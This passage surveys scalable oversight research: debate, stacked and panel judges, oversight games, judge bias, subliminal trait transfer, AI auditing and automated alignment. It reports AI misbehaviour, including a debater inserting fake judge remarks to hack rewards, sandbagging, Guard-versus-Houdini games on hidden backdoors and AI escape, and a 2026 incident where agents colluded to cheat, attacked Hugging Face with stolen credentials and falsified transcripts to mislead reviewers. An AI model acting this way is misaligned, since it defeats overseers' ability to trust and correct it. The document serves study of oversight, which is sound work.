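Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory that a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one statement from each agent, Alice can win on question q if

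∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice wins if she can make a statement x for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob says in his reply y. Each further turn adds another choice by Alice or Bob to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

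One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 78,499 primes up to a million, which is one too many. She must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice splits that half the same way, and after 20 splits a single number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. In total, the judge checks 20 additions and one number to settle a question about a million numbers.

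The theorem assumes that Bob can always tell which half is false, because it gives both agents unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge evaluates the final step correctly.

Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Both agents saw the image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest agent did not have to commit to a digit. The agents could select pixels but not fake them, so every move gave the judge true information. They stress this condition with the example of a coin flip, which two agents cannot usefully debate if nobody shows the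 coin.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real agents have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in debates between people, the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, so he can only guess which range to challenge, and he will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. The judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have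 no such test. The judge also can't reject every argument in which Bob fails to find the flaw, because that would mean rejecting sound arguments too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by restricting what Alice may argue. She has to write out her reasoning in steps that a person could check given enough time. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest agent can win with little more computation than solving the task takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the reasoning is, so people could give feedback on a whole legal contract by reading a few sentences.

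The proof assumes that the agents can predict human judgments very accurately. When those judgments vary from person to person, it also assumes that a small shift in them changes the final result by at most K times as much. The number of judgments needed grows with K², so the saving disappears if K grows too quickly with the length of the task. The researchers leave open what happens if human judgment is wrong on some questions.

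In one of their examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because it has a clear methodological flaw. She must also estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. The raters' opinions thus define what counts as a flaw, so Alice wins even if the 25% who disagree are the trained statisticians.

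The same three researchers addressed obfuscation again in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then tries to show that one of his estimates is inaccurate. In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob can assign 99.9% to each. If Alice cannot find the factor either, she cannot tell which estimate to attack.

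The theorem shows that an honest agent can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if slightly changing the probabilities of its parts does not overturn the conclusion. Alice's argument about x is not stable, because one false part in 1,000 makes the whole claim false. Some true conclusions may have only unstable arguments, and the theorem does not guarantee that an honest agent can win with those.

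### Experiments with hidden and visible evidence

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In early tests, people answered questions about long stories. Short debates did not make them more accurate, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not.

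*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to language models. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, including tasks where the judge could see everything. When no evidence was hidden from the judge, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

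These results suggest that debate's early success came partly from debaters quoting a story the judge couldn't see, which gave the judge new evidence. When the judge already has the evidence, a debate has to help in some other way, such as by giving the judge a reason to look at the right line of a program.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which a solver infers the rule behind coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed, and both then made two speeches. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to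 argue for something it thought false.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because it never catches a wrong one.

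The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through its own check, among the verdicts it got right.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
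| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt helped the consultancy judge and reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

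Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that inflated scores in Zhou's self-play experiment. A critic gives the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which the program fails. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not bring the same benefit, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

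Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and solution. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had no clear advantage. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% of the reviewed consultancy verdicts but only 31% of the reviewed debate verdicts, where it tended to summarise the critic's view instead.

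The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so this advantage does not explain why debate helped in only three.

Removing all the speeches after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who used the critic's verdicts directly would have had labels of about the same quality. The judge is useful mainly as some protection against a dishonest critic, and this experiment did not include one.

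The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general law. The two conditions also failed together in both unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The logic puzzles were much harder for the judges than the code, which makes it difficult to tell the critic's advantage from a broader difference in ability.

### What happens when debaters train to win

Debate was meant for training, where agents can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In each debate, Alice solved a problem and Bob criticised her solution. The judge gave eight verdicts. Alice's reward was the share in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the researchers also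 trained the model with the same judge but without Bob. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert remarks disguised as the judge's own comments, and 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

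Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45%. The stability is probably more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The result depended on a word limit. Without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the limit, Bob still learned to object to correct solutions, even when his prompt told him to confirm them.

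In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning. Bob then persuaded it with invented quotations, but a rebuttal by Alice restored much of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when a critic is trying to win than in the test by Elasky and colleagues, where the critic had not been trained to win. The researchers also trained a separate Bob, rewarding it for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, but this Bob improved only slowly.

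Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy improved there too, but that Bob increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

These results bear on the use of debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 in which debate training helps make a system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument requires a reward signal that developers can trust, as well as assumptions about obfuscated arguments, whether training converges, and how widely the agents explore. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that the reward signal can be trusted in mathematics. If the judge's standard is incomplete, however, a stable reward signal would keep training aimed at that incomplete standard.

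### Judges who already hold an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and those who already held mainstream beliefs improved most. After a debate, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, while human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

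Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing, and part of the rise could be due to random changes of mind, which would move any group that starts below 50% towards it.

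Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate when it was instructed to hold a false belief, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. Both changes are small, but the pattern was clearer in panels of the same model. Debate seems to have given these judges better reasons for what they already believed. The experiment's instructions to keep a perspective, but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, may partly explain the effect.

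Debate can also change people's opinions for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. These devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, averaged over debates where that side was right and debates where it was wrong. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

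### When the debaters agree on the facts

Debate can settle the case of the opened headphones if one agent has the shop's terms and the judge can verify a quotation from them. Alice proposes a full refund, Bob quotes the clause about store credit, and Alice has no good reply. If neither agent has the terms, neither can show the judge the clause, as in the example of the coin that nobody shows.

A dispute about what matters is harder to settle than one about facts. Suppose a student who has not mentioned family income asks a college chatbot for advice, and the reply has room for one more paragraph. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how to use it. Alice proposes advice on essays, and Bob proposes information about the Pell Grant. They agree on what the grant pays, who can get it and that one in five of the chatbot's users comes from a low-income family. The judge learned from pooled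 labels that favored essay advice over grant information 80% to 20%, and it chooses with those probabilities. If nothing Bob says affects the judge's preference, he wins 20% of the time.

Bob would do better to propose essay advice too, since neither agent would then have an advantage and he would win half the time. Training rewards that change, so both agents would learn to open with essay advice and the judge would stop hearing about the grant. The method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues would give the same result more openly, because Alice would state that 80% of raters prefer essay advice and the raters would confirm it.

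One reply is that arguments about values can change a judge's decision. Bob might say that most students would lose only a little by missing the essay advice, while the grant could decide whether the fifth student can afford college. He disputes no facts, but a judge that had judged only by which paragraph most people prefer might now choose differently. The debate would then have raised how much each student needs the information, which pooled labels leave out.

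This could work with a judge that already cares about need but had not considered it here. Another judge might understand the argument and still go by what most readers want. Bob can tell the judge that one student needs the information badly, but the judge decides how much that need counts against the mild preference of the other four. Irving and colleagues note that following one line of argument works well when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise.

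There is little direct evidence about values. Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and left the question to future experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by Carro's group, let models choose a side on subjective questions. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described personality over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. The same incentive leads Bob to drop the grant. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, although their arguments for the opposite side got higher ratings for quality.

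The detective stories show that argument can move a judge, but a mystery has a known culprit, so researchers can check the verdict. A similar test for values would need a record of what the people concerned want. After each student had met a financial aid adviser, researchers could ask which paragraph the student would have wanted, then see whether debate moves the judge towards those answers. Kenton and colleagues expect such subjective questions to be harder than mathematics, because a judge has less help in telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

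Under the original rules, Bob can also admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent for this, as long as it can show that the ignorance is justified. Bob could argue that the better paragraph depends on the student's family income, which neither agent knows. If the judge accepts this, the chatbot can ask the student. But Bob will learn not to raise the point if the judge always insists on choosing a paragraph.

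## What happens to errors as levels of judges are added

A critic or an assistant can make one judgment more reliable, but a stack needs several judgments to be correct. Suppose each of n levels succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. They all succeed with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three levels and 48% for seven. For all three levels of a stack to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

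### Chains and panels

That calculation describes a chain, in which each judge trains or checks the next and one failure spoils the result. Judges can also work side by side. If a panel of three rejects an answer whenever any member objects, a faulty answer gets through only if all three miss the fault. If each judge again has a 0.9 chance of catching a fault, and their errors are independent, one faulty answer in 1,000 gets through. The panel also rejects more good answers than a single judge would. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of good answers, the panel rejects about 14% of them.

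The panel's low miss rate depends on the judges making independent errors. Suppose 5% of faulty answers contain a kind of fault that none of the three judges can detect, perhaps because they were all trained on similar text. Each judge independently misses about 5.3% of the other faulty answers, so it still catches 90% overall. The panel now misses 5% of faulty answers instead of 0.1%, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not help. Zhou's panel from three model families had a milder form of this problem.

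Shared errors have the opposite effect on a chain. With the same pattern of errors, all three levels succeed 81% of the time instead of 73%, because they tend to fail on the same cases. But those failures are harder to notice, since the levels do not disagree about them.

### Oversight as a game

The 0.9 is only an assumption. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate such probabilities by having language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, oversees, and the other, Houdini, tries to get past it. Each model receives one score as a Guard and another as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

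P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They expected a model's score in a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when further ability no longer helped.

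| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify the one Mafia player (Houdini) | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge (Guard) chooses between two debaters (Houdinis) | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a harmful behaviour in a program, and the Guard inspects it | Both sides improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
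| Wargames | Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard tries to stop it | The Guard improves, Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

The last column shows the results if the strongest system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability and developers choose the best number of levels. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

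Engels and colleagues call the use of several levels nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game scores. Let g be the total gap in general ability and b Houdini's advantage over an equally able Guard, which is negative if the game favours the Guard. With n levels, each step covers a gap of g/n, so

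P(all n steps succeed) = [1 + 10^((b + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

The researchers calculate this probability for up to 20 levels and pick the highest. For example, with a total gap of 800 points and a 400-point advantage for the Guard at equal ability, the results are:

| Levels | Gap in general ability per step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
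| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Four levels are best here. Adding levels makes each step smaller and safer, but the Guard wins only 10 times in 11 even against an equally able Houdini, so every additional level also adds some risk. Engels and colleagues prove that when the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of levels approaches g × ln 10 / 400, where g is the gap in ability, or roughly one level for every 174 points. They also prove that a single step is best when a Guard and Houdini of equal ability are equally likely to win. In that case, with a gap of 800 points, the Guard would have a 1% chance of winning in one step and 0.8% in two.

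If ability helps one side more than the other, the advantage changes from level to level. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, ability helps the Guard more, so the best number of levels increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it helps Houdini more, so two levels are best over a limited range of gaps, and beyond that range one is better.

These percentages are specific to the games. The researchers measured single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure at one level does not make failure at another more likely. The models were deceptive because they were prompted to be. In Backdoor Code, more able models wrote more backdoors that worked but did not hide them better. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped.

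The games also leave out the case where the first overseer has the wrong standard, because their rules define what counts as a win and what the Guard is looking for. Suppose instead that the first judge lacks the shop's terms and wrongly approves refunds for opened headphones. Each later judge has to reproduce the verdicts of the one before it. If three levels each do so 99% of the time, the stack reproduces the first judge's verdicts about 97% of the time, so it wrongly approves nearly all of these refunds. The formula for the best number of levels doesn't address this problem, because it deals with gaps in ability, not missing information.

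### Mistakes that models have in common

Whether levels fail independently is something researchers can measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA, for multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term depends on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 70% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with four options, they would both choose the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. An older measure counted two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA does not. CAPA also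 uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choice.

The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without giving the judges a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model under review. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. So a developer who replaces a policy's own judge with a different but similar model may keep part of the bias.

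Differences between models can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. Average student accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Training on correct labels, the usual way to estimate the ceiling, gave 86.3%, but a student that also learned everything its supervisor alone got right could have reached 89.2%. This may help explain why gains vary so much between tasks, a question Burns and colleagues left open.

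Models may be becoming more alike in the mistakes they make. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. These results are correlations, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without changing its ability. The models are from early 2025 or before, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

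### Judges that favour their own answers

The most similar model to any policy is the policy itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, they compared the rank from its own model with the average rank from the other seven:

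self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This happened even when the other judges ranked those answers among the weakest. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

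This measure holds the answer fixed, so a judge does not seem biased merely because it writes good answers. But it compares models only with each other, so it can't show which ranking a doctor would agree with. A judge might rank highest the treatment it would recommend itself, without favoring its own style. In a training loop, this would have a similar effect to style bias, because the judge would keep approving the treatments the policy already recommends.

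Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that more capable judges were often no less biased toward their own answers than weaker ones, and sometimes more so. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, such as two that both recommend cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar. To measure the bias, they counted how often a judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline from pairs written entirely by other models. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

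Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good. Their scores for the same answers had a rank correlation of only 0.66. However, three human experts agreed with the resulting classification of pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If both models overlooked a real advantage in an answer, a judge that noticed it would appear biased.

Self-preference may arise because a judge favours text it finds predictable, and its own writing is usually very predictable to it. This bias could extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that also process images and found signs that models built on Qwen favour one another, with nine of 12 comparisons between different models leaning that way. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes another source of bias, preference leakage, in which a model trained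 on another model's text later gets high marks from that model or a related one. A stack where one model writes training examples and a related model scores the results would be exposed to this.

### Traits that pass through labels and scores

A judge can also change a policy in ways that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a model write five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, whose prompt said that it loved a certain animal, acted as judge. The researchers measured how much more probable each continuation was under this prompt than under a neutral one. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the first copy on these labels.

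Neither the lists nor the labels mentioned an animal. Yet on 96% of questions about its favourite animal, a model trained with DPO on labels from a judge that preferred lions gave "lion" a higher probability than a model trained on the reversed labels did. The figure was 82% for cats but 52% for pandas, about the same as chance.

Magistrali and colleagues state that the effect can strengthen over repeated rounds, but whether it did depended on the training method. After a second round, the gap between the normal and reversed models grew for all three animals when the models learned by imitating the preferred lists, but shrank for all three with DPO. A preliminary test used a judge that stated which list it preferred, which is the usual way to use a model judge. The results were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction.

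Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, brought the experiment closer to ordinary training. Their policies wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the judge's complete score was the reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization. The judge was normally the policy's own base model, prompted or further trained to prefer one animal. They compared pairs of training runs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred.

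In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and animals, the policy shifted reliably towards the judge's preferred animal. Removing the part of the reward that differed between the two judges removed the effect. The shifts were small; Kim and Choi describe one that changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. They also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that undesirable preferences of this kind carried over into the policies' answers.

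Judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer. Their scores also depended on their favourite animal, but the texts they favoured were not the ones that would move this policy towards that animal. Using an unrelated judge might therefore prevent this kind of transfer, although Kim and Choi tested only small policies, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. As in the main experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, the judge's score was the probability it gave to the text, whereas judges in practice usually write a verdict.

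In both studies, the animal was in the judge's prompt or parameters, so the judge's scores could carry information about it. A label therefore contains some information about the judge as well as the answers, and a developer who reads the labels may not be able to see the information about the judge.

### Models that read other models' transcripts

Investigators had to rely on model judges outside the laboratory after a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. Many had tasks they could not solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

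METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read in that time, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, often through large groups of sub-agents. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

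The investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data while making a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second agent review the case, and its assessment was even further from their own. It suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other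 agents on the message board had approved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. An internal OpenAI model accounted for nearly all the rest. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents had lied, but could not rule it out. The hacking agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a model would read them to check how they had obtained their answers. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

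METR had no answer key for the incident, so it could not calculate how often its agents were wrong. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors on older METR transcripts that people had already checked for misconduct. With the threshold set so that the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on their tasks and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides its ability. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers had told a model to do badly and then removed any mention of the instruction from its reasoning.

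A 5% false-positive rate can be a serious problem if misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be real. When sandbagging is more common, the auditor could still give a good estimate of how common it is. If 12.5% of transcripts get a flag, the true share is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%, provided the error rates are the same as in the test. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but do not look feasible where catching nearly every case is important. They have only begun to study whether auditors go easier on models from their own company.

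### Delegating alignment research to AI

Jan Leike (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposed plans for AI systems to take over much of the work of making AI safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan in order to criticise it. In that plan, people first check that an agent is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The agent then helps to develop a more capable agent and to gather evidence about whether the new agent is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the new agent takes over more of the work, and the process repeats.

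The case for the plan is that each agent has to understand only a slightly more capable successor, as in nested oversight, so people do not have to evaluate a vastly superior system directly. AI agents can already do some of the research. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, nine copies of Claude did far better than two human researchers on a problem where a server could score every attempt. AI help also let the investigators in METR's investigation examine more material than they otherwise could have in the time available.

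Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, think the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. Much of alignment research can't be scored automatically. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. People may make systematic mistakes in these judgments, and agents trained on human approval would learn to produce work whose errors people don't notice.

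Combining the evidence is difficult too, because studies can share the same flaw. Suppose an agent is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and researchers run three studies, each of which is nine times as likely to give a good result for a safe agent as for an unsafe one. If the studies are independent and all give good results, the odds of safety are 729:1, so the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 0.14%. If all three rely on the same honesty test and would be wrong for the same reason, the odds are only 9:1 and the chance is 10%. Treating them as independent would then greatly understate the risk, even if each study were sound on its own.

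Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problems will be worse with AI researchers, because copies of a model share parameters and training data, may make mistakes that people do not expect, and can produce far more work than people can examine. Evidence that models make similar mistakes supports part of this argument, as does METR's experience with its agents. But there is no direct comparison of how many errors remain in human and AI alignment research after review, so the claim that AI research would be worse still rests largely on reasoning rather than data.

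They accept that science often corrects its mistakes through later work. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Later work might also correct an agent's errors in alignment research, but perhaps only after developers had deployed a dangerous system because of them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a wrong assessment at one step would be discovered before the next agent could do serious harm.

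Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for judgments that people cannot check. One is to train them on easier tasks and predict how well the skill will carry over. The other is to improve the training signal with methods such as debate or recursive reward modelling, which they think lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. In a debate about the three studies, for instance, a critic could point out that they all use the same honesty test, but the judge would still have to decide how much of the evidence to discount. A judge built from the same model as the agents that ran the studies might make the same mistake they did.

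## Adding new human information to the stack

If every judge in a stack makes the same mistake, the correction has to come from outside the stack. When the judges are missing an intent that nobody recorded, the correction usually comes from a person who knows what they want. People's time is limited, so developers have to decide which outputs to show them, what to ask and when.

### Disagreements and random audits

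Suppose the shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month and two judges review all of them. 200 of the replies give the wrong refund amount, and each judge catches 90% of these, independently of the other. Another 200 promise a refund for opened headphones, and both judges accept them all because neither has the shop's terms.

The manager could review only the replies on which the judges disagree. Labels on these replies tend to be informative, like the label on the pair where the accurate answer was the longer one, because the judges can't both be right. The judges disagree about 36 of the wrong amounts (18% of 200), which the manager can correct, and both judges miss two more. But they never disagree about the promised refunds, so the manager sees none of them.

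A random audit does not depend on the judges' doubts. About 2% of the replies that both judges accept break the shop's terms. If the manager checks 100 of these replies at random, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that the manager recognises every violation. If the manager recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 63%.

Rare violations take far more checks to find. If only one accepted reply in 1,000 breaks the terms, 100 checks have about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks. A clean audit of 100 replies shows only that the violation rate is probably below 3%. Still, one discovery can justify many checks, because after seeing one promised refund, the manager can write the missing rule and the judges can apply it to all 10,000 replies.

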